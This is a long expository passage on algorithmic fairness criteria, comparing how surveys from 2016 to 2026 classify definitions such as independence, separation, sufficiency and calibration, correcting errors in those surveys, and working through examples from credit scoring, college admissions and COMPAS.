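For the college's decisions, the violation of separation is 0 bits and the violation of independence is 0.024 bits. Group and outcome share 0.073 bits of information, so the violation of sufficiency is 0.073 − 0.024 = 0.049 bits. The violations of separation and sufficiency are equal only when group and decision share as much information as group and outcome do. This is Darlington's second condition, with information in place of correlation.

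When Hertweck and Räz trained models on three standard datasets, enforcing independence also improved separation, and vice versa. Enforcing sufficiency did not improve separation, nor did enforcing separation improve sufficiency. The compromise between separation and sufficiency that Hutchinson and Mitchell had in mind is therefore the harder one to achieve, but *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) proves that a fairly accurate model can keep violations of both small. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for minimizing departures from separation while requiring equal predictive values.

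### Why the first field faded

Hutchinson and Mitchell wanted machine learning to avoid the fate of the earlier research, which in their view had largely ended after 1976. In their introduction, they wrote that the competing definitions had left researchers unable to say when one was preferable to another. In their conclusion, they gave a different reason, that the research died out as it became "less tied to the practical needs of society, politics and the law". They advised researchers to pay attention to legal and public concerns, state the values behind their definitions, and expect courts to rule on models.

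The second explanation fits the record better. Public demand continued. The NAACP called for a moratorium on culturally biased tests in 1974, and federal agencies issued the four-fifths rule in 1978, two years after the research supposedly stopped. By then Petersen, Novick, Hunter and Schmidt had argued that the choice among definitions depended on values, so another formula could not settle it.

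Differential item functioning also counts against the first explanation. It became routine for tests such as the SAT, even though it doesn't address who gets in and is therefore further from the public's complaints than any selection rule. It survived because it was practical for testing companies, which can carry it out with their own data and then remove the affected questions. Cole and Zieky, whom Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, said that the public saw the misuse of test results as a primary concern, and that the profession had generally not acted strongly against it.

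Other papers soon drew on the history. Caton and Haas (2020) opened their survey, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, with it and agreed that the first wave had reached no consensus on what fairness is or whether to quantify it. *Beyond “Fairness”* (2021), on AI in education, used it to argue that comparing groups' results had become almost the only approach in testing, and that researchers should look beyond such comparisons.

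Some test researchers think Hutchinson and Mitchell took too little from their field. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation* objects that they compared only the last step, from scores to decisions, and so missed whether a test measures the same thing for everyone. This is slightly unfair, since they did discuss differential item functioning, but they treat a test as a sum of features and pass over how the questions and scoring came about. Until 2016, for example, the SAT deducted a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, so scores depended partly on a student's willingness to risk a guess. If the test is not meant to measure that willingness, the scoring is unfair to individual students even when two groups are equally cautious on average, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

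## 2018 to 2026: how the surveys sort the definitions

Hutchinson and Mitchell sorted the old definitions by their mathematical form. Other catalogues published since 2018 sort definitions in different ways, such as by the data they need, the people they protect or the situation they suit. Definitions grouped together in one catalogue may be separated in another, so a conflict that is obvious in one can be hard to find in the other.

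### Twenty definitions and one credit classifier

Verma and Rubin searched six years of papers from the main machine learning conferences and journals, and followed the references. They kept the twenty definitions they considered most prominent, though by January 2018 the source of one definition had 208 citations and the source of another had only 1.

The surveys sorted the definitions by the information needed to check them. Some can be checked with only the model's decisions. Others also require the actual outcomes or the probabilities behind the decisions. The rest require either a comparison of people who are alike in other respects or a causal model.

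Verma and Rubin then checked the definitions on the German Credit dataset, the same 1,000 bank records that Ruggieri and colleagues had searched for discriminatory rules. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict whether an applicant had good or bad credit. They did this ten times, each time training on 90 per cent of the records and testing on a different tenth. The records seemed to contain no single women, so Verma and Rubin compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women.

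| What must be equal | Men | Women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to have good credit (independence) | 0.81 | 0.75 | fails |
| The same share, allowing for loan amount, credit history, employment and age | 0.46 | 0.49 | passes |
| Positive predictive value | 0.73 | 0.74 | passes |
| Negative predictive value (needed for sufficiency) | 0.49 | 0.63 | fails |
| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.86 | passes |
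| False positive rate (needed for separation) | 0.70 | 0.55 | fails |
| Share of all predictions that are correct | 0.68 | 0.71 | passes |
| False negatives per false positive | 0.56 | 0.62 | fails |
| Average score of people with good credit | 0.72 | 0.72 | passes |
| Average score of people with bad credit | 0.61 | 0.52 | fails |

The classifier met six definitions, failed eight and partly met two versions of calibration. Verma and Rubin illustrated the four causal definitions with a small invented causal model but did not test them.

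The verdicts depend on an unstated tolerance. Verma and Rubin accepted gaps of 0.03 as minor and rejected gaps of 0.06. Under the four-fifths rule, the classifier would also have satisfied independence, because 0.75 / 0.81 is about 0.93.

They blamed the failure of independence on the men's higher base rate, wrongly arguing that with equal base rates, equal true positive rates would guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose half of each group has good credit and the true positive rate is 0.8 in both, but the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.4. The selection rates are then 0.5 and 0.6. Their own figures imply base rates of about 0.69 for men and 0.65 for women, which account for only about one point of the six-point gap. The rest comes from the good ratings that the classifier gave to men with bad credit. A lender who accepted their explanation would look for the cause among the applicants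 and miss most of it.

The failure on treatment equality is also doubtful. This definition requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. From the selection rates and predictive values in the table, the ratio should be (0.19 × 0.51) / (0.81 × 0.27), or about 0.44, for men and about 0.47 for women. The published figures are higher, perhaps because they average the ratios from the ten test runs. But the gap between the recalculated ratios is 0.03, which Verma and Rubin accepted elsewhere.

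To test individual fairness in "Fairness Definitions Explained" (2018), Verma and Rubin had to choose how to measure the distance between people. When they treated applicants who differed only in gender as identical, 8.8 per cent of applicants got a different decision if their gender was switched. They also tried measuring distance by age, dividing the difference in years by 56, the largest difference in the data. No applicant violated the fairness condition when compared with a copy five years older or younger, but 6.7 per cent did when the gap was 25 years. They recorded a failure, though the five-year comparison alone would have been a pass.

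Finally, they retrained the model without gender, switched each applicant's gender and found no decision changed. They took this as a sign that no other feature stood in for gender. The test could not have shown that, because a model that never receives gender gives the same answer when gender is switched, whether or not it has inferred gender from, say, employment history.

More fundamentally, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the dataset's documentation contains mistakes, and that nobody can recover an applicant's sex from the column that combines it with marital status. These faults may explain why the dataset appeared to contain no single women. The comparison between men and women is therefore unreliable, as is Ruggieri and colleagues' comparison concerning 13 women. The records also cover only people the bank granted loans to between 1973 and 1975. Verma and Rubin's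 example still shows how one set of predictions can pass some definitions and fail others, but it is poor evidence about how lenders treat women.

Sorting the definitions by the data they require lets an institution with no record of outcomes see which ones it cannot check. But the scheme puts equal predictive values and equal error rates in the same group, although the two sides of the COMPAS dispute each relied on a different one.

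### Many definitions and three formulas

Narayanan's tutorial of the same year explained the definitions through the values behind them. He thought the number of definitions was worth celebrating, because technical arguments cannot settle moral debates and a search for the one true definition would therefore fail. He compared some of the conflicts between definitions to trolley problems, philosophical cases in which every available choice harms someone.

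According to a viewer's notes on the talk, Narayanan said that different stakeholders care about different rates, and that the rates in the best-known impossibility theorem are not special. People could prove similar theorems about other rates, and the theorems also apply to human decisions. The talk also covered statistical bias, the difference between an estimate's expected value and the true value, which need not involve comparing groups. COMPAS was not statistically biased as a predictor of rearrest, but rearrest is not the same as reoffending.

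Narayanan also worked with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt on reducing the criteria to independence, separation and sufficiency. The two projects are compatible, because reducing the number of formulas does not reduce the number of reasons for using them. One person may want equal selection rates because she thinks all groups have an equal claim to places, and another because he thinks the college's grades are unreliable. These views would share an entry in a catalogue of formulas but not in a catalogue of values, which might hide that both people want the same admissions.

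The three-part scheme makes conflicts easy to see, since in ordinary cases any two of the conditions exclude each other. It works less well for criteria that don't exactly match one of the three. Conditional statistical parity, for example, requires equal selection rates among people who share some legitimate characteristic. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan label it a relaxation of independence in their dictionary of names. A relaxation should be easier to meet than the original, but neither of these conditions implies the other. Suk and Han's kindergarten algorithm satisfied independence while treating equally weak readers differently.

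The conflict between independence and separation also depends on there being only two possible outcomes. Suppose applicants to a college would fail, pass or earn a distinction, and the college uses a test to decide whom to admit. In every group, it admits 20 per cent of those who would fail, 50 per cent of those who would pass and 80 per cent of those who would earn a distinction.

| | Would fail | Would pass | Would earn a distinction | Admitted |
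|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 8 + 10 + 32 = 50 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 4 + 30 + 16 = 50 |

The test is useful, the groups differ in performance, and both criteria hold exactly. If the college merged "pass" and "distinction" into "success", separation would fail, because the college admits 70 per cent of successful applicants from group 1 and about 58 per cent from group 2.

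Most catalogues concentrate on yes-or-no outcomes. Caton and Haas explain that many of the controversial decisions, such as hiring and lending, have two outcomes, and that two outcomes are mathematically more convenient. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), subtitled "Not Everything is Binary", cites an earlier catalogue by Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (2022). Even adding a third group complicates the comparison. Selection rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 have the same largest gap as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so an institution that reports only the largest gap would treat the two cases as equally unfair.

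### Choices that come before a formula

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* starts much earlier, with the choices that produce the data. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the goal, the population and the available actions, as well as how an institution collects its records, builds its model and judges the results.

A lender has repayment records only for the people it accepted. It must either extrapolate from them to everyone else or assume that its past refusals were right, which would hide any past discrimination. Records can also favour one group. If a lender counts only loans from formal banks, it will underrate immigrants who repaid informal loans. Some choices about what to record have little to do with accuracy. For example, American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, which is a judgement about how long the past should count against someone.

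Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, where the data misrepresent the world, from societal bias, where the data accurately represent an unjust world. Better sampling can reduce statistical bias, but even perfect records of crime would leave societal bias, because crime rates depend partly on what a society defines as a crime.

They also identify assumptions behind the usual ways of scoring a model. One is that each decision affects only the person it concerns, although refusing a loan to one member of a family may make it harder for another to repay. Another is that the same mistake harms everyone equally, although losing a loan for education can matter far more than losing one for a holiday home. In the admissions example, the ten people from group 1 whom the college wrongly rejects count equally, even if nine have another offer and one does not. Scoring all decisions at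 once also ignores how people later change their behaviour because of them.

The surveys separate formal criteria that need only data from those that need a measure of similarity or a causal model. Many of the criteria that need only data require the decision to be unrelated to group among people who share certain information. Independence requires this among all people, separation among people with the same outcome, and "fairness through unawareness" among people who match on every feature except group. A model satisfies the last criterion when it doesn't use group. This common form makes the line between group and individual criteria look less sharp, because conditioning on more information leaves fewer people to compare.

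They begin with single-threshold fairness, under which people with the same score get the same decision. The other catalogues here do not treat it as a separate definition. An institution that maximises its own utility will often satisfy it if the scores are accurate probabilities. In Cole's Case B, single-threshold fairness would produce the single cutoff that admitted 4.5 per cent of the minority. Listing it as a definition makes clear that a college with no fairness policy has also taken a position on fairness.

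The catalogue's breadth makes it harder to use. A lender will find many reasons to doubt its own data but no ranking of them, and may need help from someone who knows the local history.

### Groups, individuals and what the tables leave out

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) gives more space to the causes of unfairness than to fairness criteria. It lists 23 types of bias and places them on a loop in which data shape the algorithm, the algorithm shapes what users do, and users produce new data. For example, a search engine shows popular pages first, which makes them more popular.

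The survey defines ten fairness criteria and sorts seven of them in a table by whether they protect groups or individuals. The table omits treatment equality, calibration and a criterion about social connections between people. Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity are all in the group column, so a reader looking for "group fairness" might take them for variants of one idea.

Mehrabi and colleagues also recognise a middle category, subgroup fairness, which applies a group criterion to a large collection of smaller groups. Checking only the larger groups can miss unequal treatment. If a college admits 30 of 50 young women, 20 of 50 older women, 20 of 50 young men and 30 of 50 older men, it admits half of each sex and half of each age group, but it still treats older women and young men worse than the others.

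The surveys also warn that fairness criteria can, over time, harm the people they are meant to help. A bank that equalises its lending rates across groups by lending to people who cannot repay may damage those people's credit records. None of the sorting schemes covers this kind of harm, because each criterion describes only one round of decisions.

Caton and Haas sort methods for improving fairness by whether they change the data, the training or the finished model's output. They also sort fairness criteria into five families by the quantity compared, and connect three of these families to independence, separation and sufficiency.

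Their families match the abstract criteria only loosely. They link the confusion-matrix family to separation, but it includes "conditional use accuracy equality", which requires equal positive and negative predictive values and is therefore sufficiency for decisions. A reader relying on the table would look for it in the wrong family. They give no abstract criterion for balance of average scores among people with the same outcome, although this is a weaker form of separation.

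One measure in their individual family needs no groups at all. The generalized entropy index, which resembles economists' measures of income inequality, gives each person a benefit b = D − Y + 1. A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, an undeserved admission 2 and an undeserved rejection 0. If μ is the average benefit among n people, and α is a number that the analyst chooses, the index is

[1 / (nα(α − 1))] × the sum of [(b/μ)^α − 1] over everyone.

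The college makes 160 correct decisions, admits 26 people who would fail and rejects 14 who would succeed, so the average benefit is 1.06. With α = 2, the index is about 0.087. It would be zero if every decision were correct. The index measures inequality among individuals, not between groups, so it would stay the same if all 14 wrongful rejections were in group 2, as long as the totals didn't change.

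### Where calibration belongs

Calibration shows how much the schemes differ. Its basic version requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the positive outcome in every group.

| Catalogue | Where calibration stands | Its neighbours there |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and Rubin | criteria that use probabilities and outcomes | balance of average scores, a relative of separation |
| Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan | sufficiency | equal predictive values |
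| Mitchell and colleagues | counterpart, for scores, of equal predictive values | balance of average scores, overall accuracy |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | defined, but absent from the group and individual columns | none |
| Caton and Haas | a family of its own, linked to sufficiency | none outside the family |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and balanced average scores usually conflict. Verma and Rubin group the two together because they need the same data, which might lead a reader to expect them to be compatible. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put them in opposing categories, which is more informative for anyone who has to choose between them. But their scheme is less helpful to someone who has only yes-or-no decisions and wants to know whether a criterion can be checked.

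The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the definitions by moral ideas instead. It places calibration among views that fairness is about evidence, so a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and error rates among views that each group is owed equal care. This way of sorting comes closest to explaining why someone would want a given criterion.

The surveys also define calibration differently. Verma and Rubin call a score "well-calibrated" only if the chance of success among people with that score is the same in every group and equals the score itself. Mehrabi and colleagues use the term for a weaker condition, in which the chance need only be the same across groups. If half of the people with a score of 0.6 succeed in both groups, the score meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Mitchell and colleagues note that this is easily fixed by relabelling the scores, so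 that every 0.6 in this example becomes 0.5. Relabelling changes how people rank only if two scores correspond to the same chance of success or were in the wrong order.

### Shared names and wrong formulas

The most consequential error is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's definition of the false positive rate. The entry divides the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait by the number of people predicted to have it, which gives the false discovery rate. The false positive rate divides the same number by the number of people without the trait.

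The entry's definition would reverse ProPublica's complaint. The rates would be 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, instead of 45 and 23 per cent. The definition also conflicts with the entry's account of the impossibility theorem, because two groups with equal positive predictive values always have equal false discovery rates, whatever their base rates.

The same entry uses "predictive parity" for the requirement that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend. Verma and Rubin use it for equal positive predictive values, which concern everyone above a cutoff. For a score with only two values, such as "high risk" and "low risk", the two requirements differ only in that the entry's version also covers the people marked low risk. With more values, a score can meet one requirement and fail the other, as in the example at the start of two groups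 of admitted students with scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

"Treatment equality" has two formulas that can give different results. Mitchell and colleagues, like Verma and Rubin, divide the number of false negatives by the number of false positives. Caton and Haas use a ratio of error rates instead. At the college, group 1 has 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, while group 2 has 4 and 16. The ratios of these counts are 1 and 0.25, so the college fails by the first formula. It passes by the second because both error rates are 0.2 in both groups, which makes the ratio 1 in each.

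Caton and Haas's formula for "overall accuracy equality" has a related fault. It adds the true positive rate to the true negative rate without weighting them by the number of people each describes, so the sum is not accuracy. Because the true negative rate equals 1 minus the false positive rate, requiring equal sums across groups is the same as requiring an equal difference between the true and false positive rates, which Caton and Haas list separately as "equalizing disincentives". The survey therefore lists one condition twice and omits equal accuracy. For Verma and Rubin's classifier, the sums are 1.16 for men and 1.31 for women, a much larger gap than the one between their accuracies of 0.68 and 0.71.

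"Disparate mistreatment" has at least three meanings. Verma and Rubin give it as another name for equalized odds, although the term refers to a violation rather than a criterion. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the term originally covered any difference in error rates, predictive values or overall accuracy. In an overview, Caton and Haas apply it to unequal false positive rates. They also describe calibration as the requirement that these rates be similar, but define it correctly a few pages later.

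Some of the errors in these surveys are only slips. Verma and Rubin write "FPRs" in one place where they mean false negative rates, but the figures beside it are right. In the April 2020 version of their survey, Mitchell and colleagues swap two examples, attaching the one about people who received loans to the condition for people who were refused, and vice versa. Readers who know the subject will correct such mistakes without noticing, but the surveys are largely for readers who don't know it.

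Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite Lewis and repeat Lewis's mistake of crediting Linn's condition to Einhorn and Bass. The mistake also conflates Linn's condition with Einhorn and Bass's rule, though the two can require different cutoffs.

### Guides for choosing

Verma and Rubin ended by asking for work on which definition suits which situation. Karima Makhlouf and colleagues tried to supply it in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) with a diagram that leads the reader through questions about the case. The diagram marks criteria along the way as recommended, to be avoided or not to be used, rather than ending each path with one answer as a decision tree would.

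One branch excludes equalized odds and equal opportunity because they require counts of false or true negatives. A real college would have to take this branch, and could apply Cole's rule only by estimating how its rejected applicants would have done. This is a good use of a guide because the exclusion follows from the data and requires no moral judgement.

Another branch concerns decision-makers who try to conceal their prejudice. Makhlouf and colleagues advise avoiding all group criteria here, since a prejudiced institution can manipulate group statistics. In Verma and Rubin's example, a bank approves equal shares of men and women, but it picks the men at random and approves only the women with the most savings.

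The advice is less well supported than the first prohibition. Individual criteria need a measure of similarity, and a prejudiced institution, like the bank in Žliobaitė's segregated city, could manipulate that too. Group criteria can also expose some manipulation. If women who borrow from the bank repay far more often than men who do, comparing predictive values will reveal it.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) uses a table instead of a diagram, listing the setting, typical uses, advantages and disadvantages of each criterion. It recommends counterfactual fairness for audits, but warns that changing a person's race would change their whole experience of life. It lists one advantage of individual fairness as not having to choose which attributes are sensitive. But defining which people are similar may involve the same choice, because someone must decide whether a gap caused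 by discrimination makes two people different.

This table includes criteria for dividing a resource when the benefit to each person is known. For example, two patients might share 10 hours of a therapist's time, with the first gaining 1 unit of health per hour and the second gaining 4.

| Rule | Hours for each | Health gained by each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 and 10 | 0 and 40 |
| Proportional fairness | 5 and 5 | 5 and 20 |
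| Max-min fairness | 8 and 2 | 8 and 8 |

Max-min fairness makes the smaller gain as large as possible. Proportional fairness chooses a division where no change would give one patient a larger percentage gain than the other's percentage loss. These rules are closer to the philosophers' arguments about welfare than to the confusion matrix, and catalogues organised around predictions have no obvious place for them.

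Evidence that people choose better with such guides is hard to find. *EARN Fairness* (2024) gives some indication of how people choose when someone explains the metrics to them. Some participants rejected equal opportunity because it considers only qualified people, and they wanted fairness for everyone. Others rejected equal false positive rates because they did not want fairness to cover everyone. One said, "I will not consider the fairness among bad people." Some participants wanted to combine several metrics.

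Both groups give understandable moral reasons for disagreeing about separation. The first group objects to equalizing only the true positive rate, while the second objects to equalizing the false positive rate as well. But such reasons can still rest on a mistake about the case. In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate concerns defendants who were not rearrested. A participant who dismissed them as "bad people" would have confused a statistically negative outcome with a bad one. A useful trial would give people cases with known properties, let some of them use a guide, and check whether they avoid criteria that the data cannot support, but it could not score their moral choices in the same way.

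### Whether longer lists add order

The catalogues mostly use algebra to find relations between criteria. *Fair Enough* (2021) instead calculates 30 fairness metrics on real data, groups those that rise and fall together, discards the groups that do not respond when the data change, and keeps one metric from each remaining group. The study used seven datasets and several methods for reducing bias.

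This can shorten a report considerably, and it finds redundancy that depends on the circumstances as well as on the definitions, but that redundancy may not hold elsewhere. If two groups have equal base rates and a model makes few false positives in either, a gap in true positive rates will produce a similar pattern in selection rates, and an analyst might keep only one of the two metrics. In another city, where the base rates differ, the model could equalise the true positive rates and leave a large gap in selection rates. Two metrics that have moved together on seven datasets may diverge on the eighth, so an institution would need to repeat the analysis on its own data.

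Metrics can also agree in practice while the people who use them disagree in principle. An applicant who cites the true positive rate and a campaigner who cites the selection rate may get the same answer this year. If one metric is discarded and the answers diverge after the college changes its entrance test, the person who relied on the discarded metric will not have the figure to support a complaint.

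Systematic reviews follow search and inclusion rules set in advance, so that others can repeat the count, whereas Verma and Rubin chose their twenty definitions partly by judgement. The 2025 mapping of research on software fairness could therefore report which criteria appear most often in the literature as a whole. Such counts help identify neglected subjects, but they are weak evidence of a criterion's merit. Independence is popular partly because it is easy to compute, and a criterion that needs a causal model or a public debate about similarity will appear in fewer experiments even if it fits the case better.

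## 2016 to 2026: philosophers and computer scientists ask which criteria fairness requires

A catalogue of fairness criteria can show that two of them conflict without giving a reason to drop either. To find such a reason, some researchers matched each criterion with a moral theory or a belief about the world, so that people who hold that view would know which criterion to use. Others tested whether fairness requires a criterion by looking for a plainly fair case that violates it.

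### Two beliefs about the data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe selection, such as college admissions, as a passage through three "spaces", each with a defined distance between any two members. The construct space holds the qualities the college would ideally use, such as an applicant's grit. The observed space holds what it can measure, such as answers to a survey about grit. The decision space holds the results.

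They call selection fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. This applies Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness to the qualities behind the records. The college cannot check this directly. Suppose two applicants have equal grit, but one comes from a family that discouraged boasting and scores 0.5 on the survey, while the other scores 0.7. A college that treats similar survey scores alike may still admit only one of them.

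To claim fairness, the college therefore needs an assumption. Under one, called "what you see is what you get", distances between people in the records nearly match the true distances. Friedler and colleagues call the largest mismatch for any pair the distortion, and suggest thinking of the permitted distortion as very small, such as 0.01. The two applicants have a distortion of 0.2, so the assumption fails for them. If it held, equally gritty applicants would have almost equal scores, and treating applicants with similar scores alike would be enough for fairness.

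The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar abilities in the construct space, whatever the records show. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives a simpler, exact version, in which the groups are identical, and applies it to reoffending. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 20 of them in one group and 10 in the other. One recorded base rate is twice the other, and someone who holds this view would attribute the whole gap to errors in the records. Under this assumption, equal selection rates are a reasonable aim.

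Observation cannot settle the matter because the construct space is unknowable, as *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) stresses in its critique of the model. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of methods for ranking people or items, treats the two beliefs as extremes and places methods between them according to whether they aim for equal treatment or equal outcomes.

However, a method's aim doesn't reliably show what its user believes. Someone may think the records are accurate, because bad schools have left group 2 less prepared, and still want equal selection rates, because the group's members did nothing to deserve bad schools. Friedler and colleagues touch on this when they ask at what point in a person's life a college should measure ability. Two groups can be equal at birth and unequal at 18, and data about applicants can't determine which age should count.

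### Criteria as kinds of equal opportunity

In *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy* (2018), Reuben Binns argued that computer scientists had reopened philosophers' debates about equality. Binns thought that an institution should ask what it is distributing and which differences people are responsible for before it compares error rates. The answers may vary with the setting. For example, everyone gets one vote regardless of how well they would use it, but few people think that everyone should get the same loan.

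Hoda Heidari, Michele Loi, Krishna Gummadi and Andreas Krause made the connection formal in 2019. In their model, each person has circumstances c that they cannot answer for, an amount d that they deserve through effort, and a benefit u that they actually receive. In the version they call Rawlsian, opportunity is equal if people with the same d have the same prospects whatever their circumstances:

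F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d),

where F is the distribution of the benefit. Different choices of d and u produce different fairness criteria.

| Criterion | What determines desert (d) | Benefit (u) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | nothing, since everyone deserves the same | the decision |
| Separation | the actual outcome | the decision |
| Equal predictive values | the decision | the actual outcome |

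(They place the last criterion under a luck-egalitarian version of the model, because the measure of desert then depends on the predictions themselves.)

For separation, which the college with 200 applicants meets, the pairing depends on a strong assumption. When success at college is used to measure what applicants deserve, the moral argument works only if that success depends on things they can be held responsible for.

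Suppose that 30 of the 80 applicants from group 2 who would fail have worked as hard as anyone, and would succeed if they had gone to group 1's schools. If effort determines who deserves a place, 50 applicants from each group deserve one. The college admits 40 of the 50 from group 1. From group 2 it admits 16 of the 20 who would succeed and, if its errors fall evenly among those who would fail, 6 of the other 30. Equally deserving applicants therefore have an 80 per cent chance of admission in group 1 and a 44 per cent chance in group 2, although the college satisfies separation exactly. Heidari and colleagues also found in experiments that enforcing a criterion whose moral assumptions are false can badly harm the welfare of the disadvantaged group.

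The example does not imply that the college should admit all 30, because they would still fail. What people deserve is only one consideration when an institution hands out places. Matthias Kuppler, Christoph Kern, Ruben Bach and Frauke Kreuter make this their main objection in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021). They argue that metrics modelled on equality of opportunity apply only when people should get what they deserve, rather than when a resource should be shared equally, go first to the worst off, or bring everyone up to a sufficient level.

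A job centre, for example, might predict who will still be unemployed in a year. It could offer training to people at highest risk because they are worst off, or to those who have searched hardest for work. The prediction and its error rates are the same either way, so a criterion that uses only these cannot show which policy is fairer. Kuppler and colleagues want researchers to treat predicting and deciding as separate tasks. Their objection does not affect Heidari and colleagues' mathematics, but it greatly narrows the cases in which anyone could use the table to choose a criterion.

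### Error rates and the shape of risk

Error rates mix the two tasks because they depend both on how risk is spread within a group and on where the decision-maker puts the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) based their criticism of error rates on this fact in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

Suppose a judge knows each defendant's true chance, r, of committing a violent crime if released. If preventing a crime does b units of good and detaining someone does c units of harm, detention has an expected value of rb − c, which is positive when r is above c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one crime should set the cutoff at 25 per cent. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that applying this cutoff to everyone matches the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness, since each defendant faces the same standard.

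The error rates can still differ widely. In this invented example, each group has 100 defendants, and the judge detains everyone whose risk is above 25 per cent.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% risk, released | 60 | 80 |
| Defendants with a 40% risk, detained | 40 | 20 |
| People who would not offend | 54 + 24 = 78 | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| Of these, detained | 24 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 14% |

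The judge knows every risk exactly and treats equal risks equally, but an innocent member of group 1 is more than twice as likely to be in jail as an innocent member of the other group. The rates differ because group 1 has more people above the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. The fairness of a standard concerns people at the margin, close to the cutoff, while an error rate also averages over people far from it.

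To equalise the rates, the judge could release about 21 of the 40 higher-risk defendants in group 1, who would commit between eight and nine violent crimes. The judge could instead detain about 15 low-risk people from group 2, of whom one or two would offend. In ProPublica's records from Broward County, 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If 25 per cent is the right cutoff, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate that equal false positive rates would require cutoffs of 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (Their August 2018 version attaches these figures to the wrong groups, which contradicts its own remark that white defendants would face too strict a standard.)

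Hardt and colleagues had hoped that requiring equal error rates would push institutions to collect better data on the group with more errors. In Broward County, the predictions were already about as good for Black defendants as for white ones. When a defendant who was rearrested was paired at random with one of the same race who was not, the rearrested defendant had the higher estimated risk in 76 per cent of Black pairs and 75 per cent of white pairs. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the predictions for Black defendants worse by grouping high-risk and low-risk people together and giving everyone in a group its average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell. By the time it matched the white rate, the 76 per cent had dropped to 57, barely better than chance.

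A false positive rate can also fall because the police treat a group more harshly. If they arrested another 78 people from group 1 for minor drug offences, and none of them posed a risk of violence, the judge would release them all and the group's rate would drop from 31 to 15 per cent.

The argument is strong against treating unequal error rates as proof of an unfair standard, but weaker as a case for a single cutoff. The single cutoff is the regression model of the 1970s applied in another setting. Cole had objected that such a cutoff turns away too many capable applicants from the lower-scoring group, and most of those applicants are far from the cutoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that arrest records may be an inaccurate measure of risk, and that detention may harm one community more than another, which could justify different cutoffs.

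They did not think calibration was enough either. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with more than a 15 per cent chance of default. In a mostly Black neighbourhood, half the applicants have a 5 per cent chance and half a 35 per cent chance. If the bank scores applicants by address alone, everyone there gets a score of 20 per cent. The score is calibrated, since a fifth of the applicants would default, and if the white applicants there default at the same rate, it is also calibrated within groups. The bank can still use it to refuse all the safe borrowers in the neighbourhood.

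### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, turned the point about risk into a test of eleven criteria. People receive coins at random, and each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label, uses the number as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The argument has four steps:

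1. If fairness requires a criterion, every perfectly fair algorithm meets it.
2. The coin algorithm is perfectly fair. It uses only the label, which is the relevant fact and has nothing to do with the room, and no other method could predict better.
3. With suitable coins, the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria.
4. So fairness does not require any of those ten.

In the third step, Hedden puts 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125 in room A. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows.

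| Quantity that a criterion requires to be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.875 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
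| Share of predictions that are wrong | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Number predicted to get heads, divided by number who do | 1.2 | 1 |

(The last row is Thorndike's ratio from 1971, which Hedden found in a computing paper from 2017.)

The rooms differ because most coins in room A are strongly biased and easy to predict, while those in room B are close to even. Ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the difference does not come from unequal base rates, which cause the conflict that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

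Calibration within groups is the only criterion the case doesn't rule out. Because the scores are the true chances, calibration was guaranteed to hold, so the case doesn't show that fairness requires it. Hedden admits this and offers a separate reason to require it. If a score of 0.6 went with different chances in the two rooms, it would be different evidence in each room, and relying on it would seem to treat people differently because of their group.

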